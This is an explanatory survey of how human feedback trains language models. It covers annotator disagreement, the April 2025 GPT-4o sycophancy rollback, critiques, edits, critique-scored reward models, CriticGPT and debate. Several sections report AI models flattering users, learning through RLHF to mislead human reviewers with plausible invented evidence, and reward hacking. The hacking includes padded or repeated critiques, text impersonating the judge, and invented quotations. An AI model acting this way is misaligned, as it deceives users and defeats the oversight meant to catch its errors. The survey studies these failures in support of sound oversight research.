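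Chen and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people preferred answers that agreed with them and judged assertive answers to be more factual than they were. A model trained on such choices can become sycophantic, meaning it flatters users or agrees with them even at the expense of the truth. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* raises a question, inspired by OpenAI co-founder John Schulman, about whether the person who wrote a prompt should also judge the answers. Someone else has less reason to enjoy the flattery, but separating the two jobs is awkward in long conversations because the chat can't continue until somebody has chosen a reply.

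### Can better labelling remove these faults?

Developers can reduce some of these faults with clearer instructions, more suitable labellers and more checking. Discussion also raises agreement, which rose to about 95% when Stiennon and colleagues discussed comparisons with each other. Part of that gain may come from people giving way to each other, but a shared understanding of the task would have the same effect.

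NVIDIA told its annotators to focus on substance, and *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) examines the reasons they wrote for their choices. A language model classified 90.1% of these reasons as mentioning qualities such as helpfulness and correctness, 5.9% as mentioning style and 1.4% as mentioning sycophantic factors. The paper takes this as a sign that the guidance worked. However, written reasons are weak evidence that style had no influence, because someone who finds a long answer more informative will write "more informative". Chen and colleagues found that stated reasons followed perceived qualities more closely than they followed measured features. Written reasons do carry some information. In Community Alignment, 60.4% of them matched at least one of the features that Movva and colleagues had found in the pair being compared, against 33.3% for randomly chosen features.

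Expert annotators help when the difficulty is technical. More than half of HelpSteer3-Preference consists of science, coding and multilingual samples labelled by specialists, who can notice errors that a general annotator would miss. But *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, a study of mental-health safety, attributes disagreement among its experts to different frameworks and norms, so hiring more experts from the same schools of thought would reproduce it. InstructGPT's screening test does not prove that selecting annotators helps either. The unscreened group agreed more often, although higher agreement does not guarantee better labels.

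Filtering has the clearest experimental support when it targets a known fault. In Arena, people often chose an unsafe answer over one that correctly refused a harmful request. Movva and colleagues swapped the chosen and rejected answers in the 1,000 pairs that showed this pattern most strongly, then trained a small reward model on the result. Its accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2% (guessing would give 25%), with no measurable loss in its other abilities. This works because the researchers knew which answer they wanted and replaced the users' judgement with their own, which is easier to defend for dangerous requests than for a dispute about tone. General filtering is less certain to help. Stiennon and colleagues saw no benefit from leaving out labellers with poor agreement rates.

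Developers can also model each annotator instead of treating disagreement as error. In the Community Alignment dataset, most people prefer lists to paragraphs, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% prefer paragraphs. Adjusting for this one preference, learned from up to 16 of each person's conversations, improved predictions of that person's other choices by up to 1.1% on a standard measure. Chen and colleagues gained less from modeling individuals in the PRISM dataset, where the typical participant had only six conversations. Information about each person raised accuracy by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of people in general raised it by 1.11 points.

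Asking people what they want works only if the answer is specific. In PRISM, participants' ratings of how much they valued qualities such as factuality barely predicted which measurable text features they rewarded. But people who had asked for shorter answers in other conversations gave length less weight. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) showed people the reasons a preference model inferred from a choice and let them correct those reasons. In experiments with about 450 people each, on moral dilemmas and on films, these corrections improved predictions of later choices. The researchers did not use the corrected preferences to train a language model.

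### Labels from ordinary users

Products with millions of users generate feedback at almost no cost per label. A user may click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, choose between two replies, or edit a reply before using it. If a user corrects a comparison sign in a merging function the model wrote, the original and edited versions form a preference pair. However, the company sees the edit only if it happens inside the product, and the user may have changed the code for reasons specific to their project.

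A thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating carries less information than a comparison because there is no second answer to the same prompt. A thumbs-up may reflect an easy question or a good mood as much as a good reply. Comparisons avoid this problem, and users know better than hired labellers what they meant by their own prompts. But users have no reason to choose carefully, and the company can't include test questions or ask them to judge the same pair twice.

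Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose estimating each user's attentiveness from their choices. Their method draws the two replies from different models, one stronger than the other. If the stronger model A gives the better reply with probability μ, a user with attentiveness η chooses it with probability

P(A) = 1/2 + η(μ − 1/2)

A user who clicks at random has an η of 0 and chooses A half the time. With μ at 0.74, a fully attentive user chooses A 74% of the time. After enough choices, the developer can tell the two kinds of user apart and drop the labels of those who seem careless.

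Cai and Li tested whether filtering out careless users improves training, using 400 simulated users who made 50 choices each. Attentive choices came from a reward model and careless ones from coin flips. They kept the 80% of users who seemed most attentive and trained a model on their choices with DPO. In the main tests, filtering raised the trained model's win rate against the untrained model by one to six points. Filtering made no difference when both replies came from the same model, because attentive and careless users then choose alike.

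The formula also can't distinguish inattention from unusual taste. A fully attentive user who finds A better 60% of the time chooses it as often as a careless user (η = 0.2) who always finds A better. In most of their analysis, Cai and Li resolve this by assuming that μ is known and equal for all users. Under that assumption, someone who consistently prefers the weaker model's style would look careless, and the filter would remove disagreement that a developer might want to keep. The experiments used simulated users, so they could not show how often this would happen with real ones.

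### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. The new version was noticeably sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. The company changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April and the next day began a rollback to the previous version that took about 24 hours.

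OpenAI trains its chat models on several reward signals, whose relative weights shape the result. The GPT‑4o update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes that user feedback probably amplified the shift, because such feedback can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI published no experiment that isolates the effect of the clicks. Its shorter first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

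Several checks failed to stop the release. OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good, but none of those used to approve a launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but a small share of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. OpenAI decided to launch based on that trial, and later called this the wrong decision. Such trials count thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side choices and usage, so this one relied partly on the same kind of feedback as the new reward. If users give flattery a thumbs-up, a flattering model will score well in both training and the trial.

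OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let behaviour problems block a launch even when user trials look good. It still described thumbs data as often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher whose reaction appears in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, considers it risky to include thumbs-up data at all, because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong. His view is close to OpenAI's, since OpenAI's argument for using the data is about thumbs-down ratings.

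## What do critiques, edits and marked passages add to a label?

A preference label records which of two interval-merging functions a labeller chose, but not why. A critique such as "this fails when intervals touch at an endpoint" gives the reason, an edit fixes the fault, and a mark on the comparison sign shows where the fault is. If the function has 20 lines and the labeller marks one line and ticks one of 19 complaints, there are 380 possible responses, which can carry up to 8.6 bits of information. A choice between two answers carries at most one bit.

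The basic training loop can't use a written critique directly. Developers can have a model revise the answer according to the critique, then train the policy to imitate the revision or to prefer it to the original. They can also include the critique in a model's input during training, or use human critiques to train a reward model to base its scores on good reasons.

### How people write critiques and edits

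*HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a collection of critiques and edits that NVIDIA commissioned. Annotators read two answers to the same prompt and wrote 2 to 10 sentences about each, starting with a fixed phrase that graded the answer from "not" to "perfectly" helpful. Three to five people critiqued each answer. More than 7,000 people from over 80 countries took part, and the cleaned data covers 81,642 answers. The average critique is 438 characters long, but critiques of code average 519 because annotators could point to concrete faults.

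Other annotators then edited the answers to address the critiques. They edited only answers in the middle of the scale, since perfect answers need no fixes and useless ones need a complete rewrite. Most edited answers stayed about the same length, but code grew by 782 characters on average, probably because editors added comments or handled extra cases. The final set contains 14,461 answers with edits.

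In the early stages, editors often ignored the critiques and made whatever changes they thought were needed. These edits shortened answers by 122 characters on average, while edits that followed the critiques lengthened them by 33. Wang and colleagues suggest that editors had an incentive to cut because deleting text is easier than writing it. NVIDIA had these tasks redone and kept the bad edits as negative examples. The data also didn't record which critiques an editor had used, so the researchers used a language model to compare each critique with the editor's summary of changes, and dropped critiques that the summary didn't address.

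### Imitating the revised answer

An early method trains the policy on revisions as if they were demonstrations. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2023), a model based on GPT-3 summarised a Reddit post, and an annotator described the summary's most important shortcoming. The model wrote five revisions with the critique in its prompt and picked the one it judged to incorporate the critique best. The researchers then trained GPT-3 to produce that revision from the post alone, without the original summary or the critique.

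After GPT-3 was trained on summaries revised using 5,000 critiques, evaluators preferred its summaries to human-written ones 31.3% of the time. The rate was 28.9% after training on human-written summaries and 27.3% after training on the unrevised summaries, each with a standard error of 1.7 points. The human-written summaries were generally better than the revisions, but Scheurer and colleagues suggest that GPT-3 learned to reproduce the revisions more closely. After training on 1,000 examples of either kind, it predicted new revisions better than new human-written summaries.

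In the same study, the researchers trained a reward model on 5,000 preference comparisons and used it to pick the best of 64 summaries for each post. This beat every imitation method but required generating 64 summaries per request. When the same reward model picked from 64 summaries by the critique-trained model, the win rate against human summaries rose to 50.8%, which suggests that the critiques and comparisons provided different information.

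Much of the benefit of revising came without any critique. The group's earlier paper, *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022), includes prompts for revising with and without a critique. Both ask for a better summary, but only one contains the critique and an instruction to incorporate it. In the 2023 study, evaluators preferred the revision to the original 59.4% of the time when the model had seen no critique, and 63.9% when it had. About two-thirds of the gain over 50% came from simply asking for a revision. Choosing the best of five revisions raised the figure to 69.1%.

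The model also followed many critiques incorrectly or not at all. Even the selected revisions addressed the critique's main point only 57.4% of the time, compared with 30.8% for revisions written without the critique. Smaller models could barely follow a critique. When told to remove particular offensive words from a sentence, the largest version of GPT-3 got the result exactly right 38.5% of the time, and the smaller ones 8.2% at most. Current models follow instructions much better, but the critic's wording can still affect the result. In the 2022 paper, 100 critiques were enough to beat the model that wrote the original summaries, but the researchers wrote those critiques themselves and often stated what the revision should include. In 2023, 100 critiques from hired annotators, which varied more, were not enough to beat the original model.

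### Pairing the original with its revision

Training a model to imitate a revision doesn't mark the original answer as worse, but pairing the two as a preference label does. If the original merging function checks for "less than" and the revision checks for "less than or equal to", the two may be identical in every other way, including comments and length. The preference then reflects only the comparison sign, whereas two independently written functions would usually differ in other ways too.

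When DPO compares an answer with its edited version, the two are identical up to the first edited token, so their contributions to the loss cancel up to that point. Only that token and the text after it can affect the loss.

In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) built preference pairs from marked passages. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, answered demanding questions about restaurant reviews, news articles, Wikipedia pages and AI papers. Four annotators highlighted passages they liked or disliked, ticked reasons from a list, and chose the better of two answers. Across 277 annotated answers, they marked 1,303 passages they disliked and 145 they liked. Llama then rewrote each answer one disliked passage at a time, from left to right. The researchers paired each new version with the one before it and treated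 the newer one as better, which yielded 1,303 pairs.

Annotating two answers took 455 seconds, 9% longer than the 419 seconds for a plain A/B choice. The difference was probably small because annotators had to read a hard question and two long answers carefully in either case. Each annotation session produced an average of 10.4 pairs instead of one. CH-Wang and colleagues warn against reading this as a tenfold gain, because not all pairs are equally useful for training.

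On the 100 items that all four people annotated, agreement on the A/B choice was moderate (κ = 0.47), but agreement on the exact passages and reasons was negligible. The researchers argue that marking different passages isn't disagreement, because annotators didn't have to mark every fault and might accept one they had missed if someone else pointed it out. They didn't test this by showing annotators each other's marks.

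The researchers trained the same Llama model in several ways and compared the resulting models by Elo, the rating system used in chess. Four people made 263 comparisons on 40 new prompts, and GPT-4 made 2,898 comparisons on 138 prompts.

| Training data | Elo, human judges | Elo, GPT-4 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 1383 | 1355 |
| Imitation of fully revised answers | 1377 | 1353 |
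| A/B labels | 1465 | 1376 |
| Original paired with first edit | 1525 | 1435 |
| Original paired with full revision | 1612 | 1617 |
| Single edits, reduced to 277 pairs | 1620 | 1602 |
| Single edits, all 1,303 pairs | 1634 | 1629 |

On the usual Elo scale, the 169-point lead of all single edits over A/B labels means winning about 73% of comparisons. The 95% confidence interval is 4 to 247 points, so the true win rate could be between just over 50% and about 81%. Splitting the revision into single edits gained little over the full revision, and the difference was not statistically significant. Imitating the revised answers did not improve the model, but pairing the same revisions with the originals helped a great deal, so the model seems to have learned from the contrast between the two versions.

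However, the comparison with A/B labels wasn't quite even, because the revision-based preference methods started from the model that had already imitated the revised answers, while training on A/B labels started from the original Llama. This probably made little difference, since the two starting models scored almost the same, but the experiment doesn't rule out an effect. The study also didn't test whether Llama could revise its answers as well without seeing the human marks. If Llama improves its answers when simply asked to, as GPT-3 did, some of the gain didn't come from the annotators. The study used only one 8-billion-parameter model and very few annotators, so it is also unclear whether the method would improve a leading model. The list of reasons was designed for answers based on documents, and the researchers expect code to need a different interface.

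Pairs that differ so little also cause a problem for DPO, which rewards a growing gap between the probabilities of the two answers even if both probabilities fall. DPO training on the single-edit pairs sometimes made the model's output degenerate, so the researchers used a different loss for all the revision-based pairs.

### Training a model to follow critiques

In another approach, each training example contains the request, the faulty answer, the critique and the corrected answer, and the model learns to write the correction from the other three. Given the faulty merging function and the comment about touching endpoints, it would learn to change the comparison sign. Tayal and colleagues point out that the model can learn how a comment leads to a correction because the critique stays in the input.

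A model trained this way needs a critique when it is used, so Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA trained two models on the HelpSteer3 data. One imitates the human critiques, and the other edits answers to follow them. At first, the editor left about 30% of answers unchanged even when the critiques named clear faults. Human edits keep most of the original words, so imitation training rewards copying the answer, which gets most tokens right. The team stopped the copying with reinforcement learning, using a reward model trained to prefer good edits to both unchanged answers and edits that ignored the critiques.

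Critiques seem to help an editing model on hard prompts but not on easier ones. On Arena Hard, a benchmark of demanding prompts, the original answers scored 85.0, those revised by an editor trained without critiques scored 84.5, and those revised by an editor trained with critiques scored 86.4. On AlpacaEval, which has easier prompts, the editor trained without critiques scored higher than the one trained with them, 67.4 to 64.4. The Arena Hard scores have a margin of error of about 1.5 points, so this pattern is plausible but not firmly established.

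With many critiques and drafts per prompt, the full system reached 92.7 on Arena Hard, and human judges found its answers better on 16 prompts, worse on 7 and about the same on 21. The researchers also trained models on its outputs so that they could write the improved answers directly. This raised Llama-3.3-70B from 62.4 to 88.8 on Arena Hard, but the gain mostly reflects learning from a stronger model, because the drafts came from a Nemotron model that already scored 85.0. Training the Nemotron model on the same outputs added only 3.4 points.

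### Labels on single steps and passages

People can also score parts of an answer without writing anything. A process reward is based on the quality of the steps or reasons rather than the final result. OpenAI's PRM800K dataset from 2023 contains about 800,000 labels on individual steps in solutions to maths problems. A reward model learns to predict such labels and then scores the steps in new rollouts.

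Basic GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage, a problem that step labels address. Suppose all eight merging functions sort the list correctly, but only two use the right comparison sign. With one reward per function, the six failures get an advantage of −0.58 on every token, including the correct sorting code. If training scores the two steps separately, all eight get the same reward for sorting, so the advantage there is zero. The comparison step gets +1.73 in the two correct versions and −0.58 in the others, so the whole correction applies to the comparison line.

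Tayal and colleagues report that step labels substantially outperformed labels on the final result in the studies they survey. But step labels are expensive, and some tasks don't divide into steps that are clearly right or wrong. In a short story, for example, a strange second paragraph may turn out to be necessary for the ending. Fine-grained RLHF, another 2023 method, applied the idea to passages of text, with separate rewards for different qualities. Like step labels, these rewards show where a fault is but, unlike a critique, don't explain it.

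### Rewarding a reward model for its reasons

A generative reward model writes a critique before it gives its verdict. Developers often train these models by reinforcement learning on preference labels, with a reward of 1 when the verdict matches the human choice. But there are only two possible verdicts, so a random guess earns the reward half the time. A model can also reach the right verdict for a bad reason. For example, it might choose the correct one of two merging functions because its comments are clearer, and training would reinforce that reason along with the verdict.

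Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, measured how often models reach a correct verdict but give a flawed critique. They had models judge pairs of answers from HelpSteer3, then used Gemini 2.5 Pro to compare the core arguments in each model's critique with those in the human critiques. Critiques were flawed for 26.1% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts, 33.6% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's and 44.2% of those from a specialised 7-billion-parameter reward model. On maths problems, where guessing rarely works, correct answers almost never came with invalid reasoning.

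These figures depend on treating the human critique as the standard. The researchers checked the method on 49 critiques that they had labelled by hand, and it matched their labels on 45. Asking Gemini directly whether a critique was correct matched only 36. With a sample this small, 45 out of 49 is compatible with a true accuracy from about 81% to 97%. The method would also count a model's critique as wrong if it found a real fault that the human critics missed. Since the annotators in the marked-passages study rarely picked the same passages, this could happen often, and the true share of unsound critiques may be lower than reported.

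The method, called RM-NLHF, adds a reward for agreeing with the human critique:

- −1 if the output has the wrong format
- 0 if the verdict is wrong
- 1 if the verdict is right but the critique doesn't match
- 1 + λ if both the verdict and the critique match

The constant λ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of the critique in the combined reward. Suppose the reward model judges one pair eight times and picks the right answer every time, but only five of its critiques match the human one. Rewarding the verdict alone would give all eight judgements an advantage of zero. The combined reward gives the five judgements with matching critiques an advantage of +0.77 and the other three −1.29. λ has no effect on these values here, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which grows with λ.

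Most preference datasets contain no human critiques. Wang and colleagues at Alibaba therefore trained another model, MetaRM, to predict the combined reward from the prompt, the two answers and the generated critique. MetaRM learns from the examples that have human critiques and predicts the reward for the rest. The researchers keep updating it during training, because its accuracy otherwise falls as the reward model's critiques change. In one test, human critiques for half the examples gave results comparable to critiques for all of them. Adding the critique reward only to examples with human critiques gave worse results than ignoring critiques, which the researchers attribute to conflicting reward signals.

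The main training set for RM-NLHF had about 164,000 pairs, of which 36,255 included human critiques. The paper reports an overall accuracy of 64.8% for the 7-billion-parameter version, but the seven benchmark scores it lists average 63.4%. The same model without the critique reward averaged 61.6%, a difference of about 1.9 points. When the researchers trained a policy with each version, LLM judges preferred the answers from the RM-NLHF policy in 52.3% of comparisons and those from the policy trained without the critique reward in 39.4%.

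The critique reward was also open to reward hacking. When the score counted only how many human points a critique covered, the model wrote too many criticisms in order to cover more of them. The researchers switched to a score that also penalises irrelevant points. After longer training, the model began to repeat the same criticism, so they instructed the comparison model to check for repetition.

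### From critiques to checklists

RM-NLHF reduces each critique to a single judgement of whether it matches. This discards which points the model got right, which it missed and which it got wrong. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, try to keep that detail. A language model turns each human critique into a list of key points, and one part of the system, the rubric generator, learns to write such lists for new pairs. Another part checks whether a generated critique covers each point correctly, omits it or gets it wrong. With m matched, u missing and e incorrect points, the score is

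q = 2m / (2m + u + 2e)

With three matched points, one missing and one incorrect, the score is 6 / (6 + 1 + 2) = 0.67. Incorrect points count twice as much as missing ones in the denominator, so the score would be 0.86 without the incorrect point and 0.75 without the missing one. The reward is 1 + λq for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, however good the critique is.

The list also helps when every attempt reaches the wrong verdict and the group would otherwise provide no training signal for GRPO. EnGRICH gives the reward model one of its failed critiques, with the missing and incorrect points marked but without the right verdict, and prompts it to try again. If the new verdict is correct, the new attempt replaces the failed one in the group. The new verdict could be correct by luck, since there are only two options, but the critique is also scored against the list.

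Li and colleagues trained on 12,000 pairs with human critiques and 48,000 with preference labels only. They compared the methods on seven benchmarks and two base models:

| Method | Average accuracy, Qwen3-4B | Average accuracy, Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 62.9% | 63.1% |
| Imitating human critiques | 61.4% | 65.2% |
| GRPO, rewarding the verdict only | 65.9% | 67.4% |
| RM-NLHF | 66.3% | 67.2% |
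| EnGRICH | 69.2% | 70.3% |

In this comparison, RM-NLHF was slightly better than rewarding the verdict alone on one model and slightly worse on the other. The test was run by a competing method's developers on different base models, so it doesn't refute the original result, but the benefit of matching human critiques looks less certain. EnGRICH's lead may also reflect knowledge passed to the smaller models from Qwen3.7-Max, a much stronger model that wrote the reference lists and the labels for the checker.

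Removing the score q from EnGRICH's reward on Gemma3-12B lowered average accuracy by 2.2 points and raised the share of correct verdicts with flawed critiques from 17.1% to 25.8%. Removing the second attempts lowered accuracy by only 1.0 point. In this system, the critique kept much of its value when compressed into a number. When the researchers used the lists only for the 12,000 pairs with human critiques, accuracy was 67.4%, no better than rewarding the verdict alone. Human critiques thus improved accuracy mainly when the system extended them to the other 48,000 pairs.

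The improvement carried over to policy training. A 4-billion-parameter policy scored 15.2 on a newer version of Arena Hard before training. After 100 training steps, it scored 21.4 with EnGRICH and 19.2 with the verdict-only reward model. On IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, EnGRICH raised the score from 84.8 to 87.1, while the verdict-only reward model lowered it to 83.7.

### When the critique is wrong

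A critic who misunderstood the request might complain that the merging function should not merge intervals that touch. If the model follows this critique, it will replace a correct comparison operator with a wrong one. A policy trained to imitate the revision then learns the faulty code, and one trained on the revision and the original as a preference pair learns to prefer the faulty code. Tayal and colleagues warn that models trained with critiques in their input may learn to follow them even when they are wrong.

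As with the HelpSteer2 ratings, NVIDIA kept only the three critiques of each answer that agreed most. Wang and colleagues concluded from early examples that outliers were usually mistaken. But a critic who disagrees with the others may be right. If four annotators test the function only on clear overlaps, they will call it perfectly helpful, and the filter may discard the critique from the fifth, who tried [1,3] and [3,5]. HelpSteer3 sometimes lost this kind of information even when the majority was right, because the final set also left out critiques that the editor had ignored.

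Human critiques also reflect their writers' preferences. The RM-NLHF paper warns that the HelpSteer3 critiques may not suit groups with different preferences, such as people in other regions or cultures. A reward model trained to match these critiques would give lower scores to reasons that the annotators didn't share.

Developers can detect some of these errors before training. A critique contains a specific claim, so a second person can check it, which isn't possible with an unexplained choice. Developers can also check whether the revision is better than the original. They can test both versions of the merging function on [1,3] and [3,5], but for an essay, someone has to read both versions and choose, which means collecting another preference label. Neither Scheurer and colleagues nor CH-Wang and colleagues required a person to approve each revision before training on it, though CH-Wang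 and colleagues acknowledge that a half-revised answer may be worse than the original because its parts no longer fit together.

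## What happens when reviewers cannot judge the answer unaided?

A label or critique can only reflect the faults that the reviewer notices. Suppose a reviewer tests a function that merges overlapping intervals on [1,4] and [2,6], gets [1,6] and approves it. A version that fails to merge intervals that share only an endpoint would pass the same test. If it also came with tidy comments and a confident explanation, the reviewer might prefer it to a correct version, and training would then make similar answers more likely.

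### More convincing, but no more correct

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether ordinary RLHF has this effect, using two tasks with known answers. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote Python programs for hard algorithmic problems. People judged outputs from before and after RLHF on 250 questions per task, without knowing which model had written them. Thirty-five people judged the reading task, with three minutes per answer. Ten student programmers judged the programs, with ten minutes for each, and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

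For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models, one based on people's verdicts on similar arguments and the other on general preferences from Arena. They had too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest unit tests. This imitated the reviewers in a pilot study, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The programming result therefore comes from training a model against an imitation of hurried reviewers rather than their actual labels.

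| Task and source of reward | Change in human approval (points) | Wrong outputs approved, before → after | All verdicts that were wrong, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on similar arguments | +6.0 | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, Arena preferences | +9.4 | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three set-ups. In the first, reviewers ended up doing worse than they would have by guessing between the two answers. They used the full three minutes on the reading task and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model, so they weren't trying less hard. After training, the model's invented evidence was more plausible and its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent. Its faulty programs were harder to read but often passed every test the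 reviewers wrote, although the model had no access to those tests.

When the researchers rewarded correctness instead, the model improved at the tasks and misled people far less often, which suggests that the original reward had caused the misleading answers. The models had only about seven billion parameters, and the study didn't vary the reviewers' skill or time limits, so its percentages are a poor guide to how often a leading model would mislead a careful expert.

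*Machine Bullshit* (2025) later reported that RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect satisfaction rating to more than 80%, while empty rhetoric, unverified claims and other misleading language became more common in a marketplace test. These figures describe the answers, whereas Wen and colleagues measured reviewers' mistakes. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on maths problems with a much weaker model as the judge. The reward kept rising while accuracy fell. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of solutions contained text impersonating the judge or another participant. A person would probably notice that trick, so the experiment confirms the danger of a weak judge but doesn't show that people would have been fooled.

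### A model that points out faults

Before the reviewer judges the answer, a second model can read it and write a critique listing possible errors. A reviewer might not think to test touching intervals, but once the critique gives [1,3] and [3,5] as an example, the reviewer only has to run the function on them.

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI (2022) trained a model to imitate human critiques of summaries. They then asked labellers to find as many faults as they could, with or without eight suggestions from the model. Some of the summaries contained a flaw that another labeller had deliberately hidden. Assisted labellers found the hidden flaw 45% of the time and unassisted ones 27%, each with a standard error of about five points. The writers of the misleading summaries considered 71% of the assisted critiques valid, against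 73% of the unassisted ones, so assisted labellers found more flaws without a much higher rate of false complaints.

### CriticGPT

Two years later, OpenAI moved from summaries to code with CriticGPT, a critic based on GPT-4. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) needed code with known faults, so they paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's answers and describe each one as if they had found it in a code review. For the merging function, a contractor might change "less than or equal to" to "less than" and note that touching intervals are no longer merged. Contractors also checked that an existing critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts, which made the bugs harder to spot.

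The same contractor then compared three model-written critiques with one made from the bug descriptions. The contractor rated whether each critique caught the inserted bug, covered all serious problems, and contained invented bugs or trivial complaints, then gave it an overall score for helpfulness. OpenAI trained a reward model to predict the overall ranking and used PPO to train the critic against that reward model. Knowing the bug in advance helped contractors agree on their ratings. Critics trained without inserted bugs did much worse in OpenAI's automated tests.

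CriticGPT caught far more inserted bugs than human reviewers. For bugs that ChatGPT had made on its own, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. The human reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each critique, so time pressure alone doesn't explain why people miss bugs. However, these reviewers were typical of OpenAI's usual workforce, and the researchers expected that some people could do better than the model.

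A critic that makes more complaints will find more real bugs and also invent more. OpenAI controlled this balance by generating 28 candidate critiques and choosing the one with the highest value of

reward model's score + w × number of passages criticised

A larger w favours longer critiques. When contractors started from CriticGPT's critique and could delete, edit or add comments, they covered more serious problems than contractors working alone. Their critiques contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT's, but more than those written without assistance. Training on critiques penalises good answers when bugs are invented and rewards bad answers when bugs are missed. McAleese and colleagues didn't know which balance between these errors would produce the best policy, because finding out would require a separate round of labelling and training for each setting.

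They also ran the critic on ChatGPT training data that a first reviewer had rated "flawless", most of it not code. When the critic reported a problem, second reviewers who saw the critique agreed 24% of the time that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Second reviewers without critiques lowered the ratings of "flawless" answers this much only 6% of the time. The rates differ both because the critic selected more suspicious answers and because it told reviewers what to look for. Some reviewers may also have accepted the critique without checking it.

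### When assistance sways the reviewer

Google DeepMind had paid raters check sentences from Gemini's answers for factual accuracy. *Human-AI Complementarity* by Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) reports that an AI checker with a search engine was right on 87.7% of 1,918 sentences, compared with 80.6% for a majority vote of unaided raters. On the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, the raters were more accurate than the AI, at 71.3% against 60.5%. Leaving those sentences to the raters and the rest to the AI gave an overall accuracy of 89.3%.

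The researchers then showed raters different parts of the checker's output for these difficult sentences. Search results with quoted evidence raised the average rater's accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3%. They improved raters' verdicts when the AI's own conclusion was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict helped more when the AI was right, but when it was wrong, raters did worse than with no help. Showing one argument for "accurate" and one for "inaccurate" made no difference, whether the AI was right or wrong.

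With evidence-assisted raters, the combined system reached 91.3%, up from 89.3%. Part of this gain may come from practice, because the assisted ratings came from a later round that was open to people who had taken part before. In a still later round, the combined system reached 90.3% with unassisted raters. By then, the evidence no longer helped raters, and showing them the AI's full output with its verdict and confidence made them less accurate.

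### Debate

In debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, two models argue for different answers and the reviewer judges which is right. Researchers usually compare it with consultancy, where a single model argues for an assigned answer that may be wrong. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that, in an earlier study of human consultancies, many of the judges' errors arose because the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence. In a debate, the opponent can point out that evidence.

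Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested 507 people across five conditions on little-known scientific and technological developments. Participants chose between two statements, read arguments by Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. Carro, Mester and colleagues also ran similar tests with language models as judges.

| Judge and format | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Statistically significant |
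|---|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | Yes |
| People, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | No |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.9% | 90.4% | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 79.0% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4, consultancy | 84.4% | 76.6% | Yes |
| Gemma-3-4B, debate | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

The result for people is encouraging but uncertain. The debate group started below 50%, so even random changes of mind would have raised its accuracy somewhat. Judging from the percentages, the group had about 92 people, too few to rule out a final accuracy close to chance. Combining several people's verdicts, weighted by their confidence, gave 65.3% accuracy. Discussion among the judges after the debate did not improve accuracy.

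These experiments measured judgements without training a model on them. Kenton and colleagues did train on debate, but with a model as the judge. One policy alternated between solving maths problems and criticising solutions, and the judge voted eight times on each exchange. If six votes went to the solver, the solver's reward was 0.75 and the critic's 0.25. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% when an answer key supplied the reward. Accuracy also stayed near its peak as training continued, whereas it fell without the critic. This stability matters more than the two-point gain in peak accuracy, because developers wouldn't know when to stop training on a task with no answer key.

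The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early trials without a word limit, its critiques grew longer until it won on almost every problem, so the researchers capped them at 50 to 150 words. Even with a cap, the critic invented quotations from the solution when the judge was deliberately weakened. Letting the solver reply made that judge more reliable. Kenton and colleagues describe concurrent work by Wells and colleagues in which debate training made solutions more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

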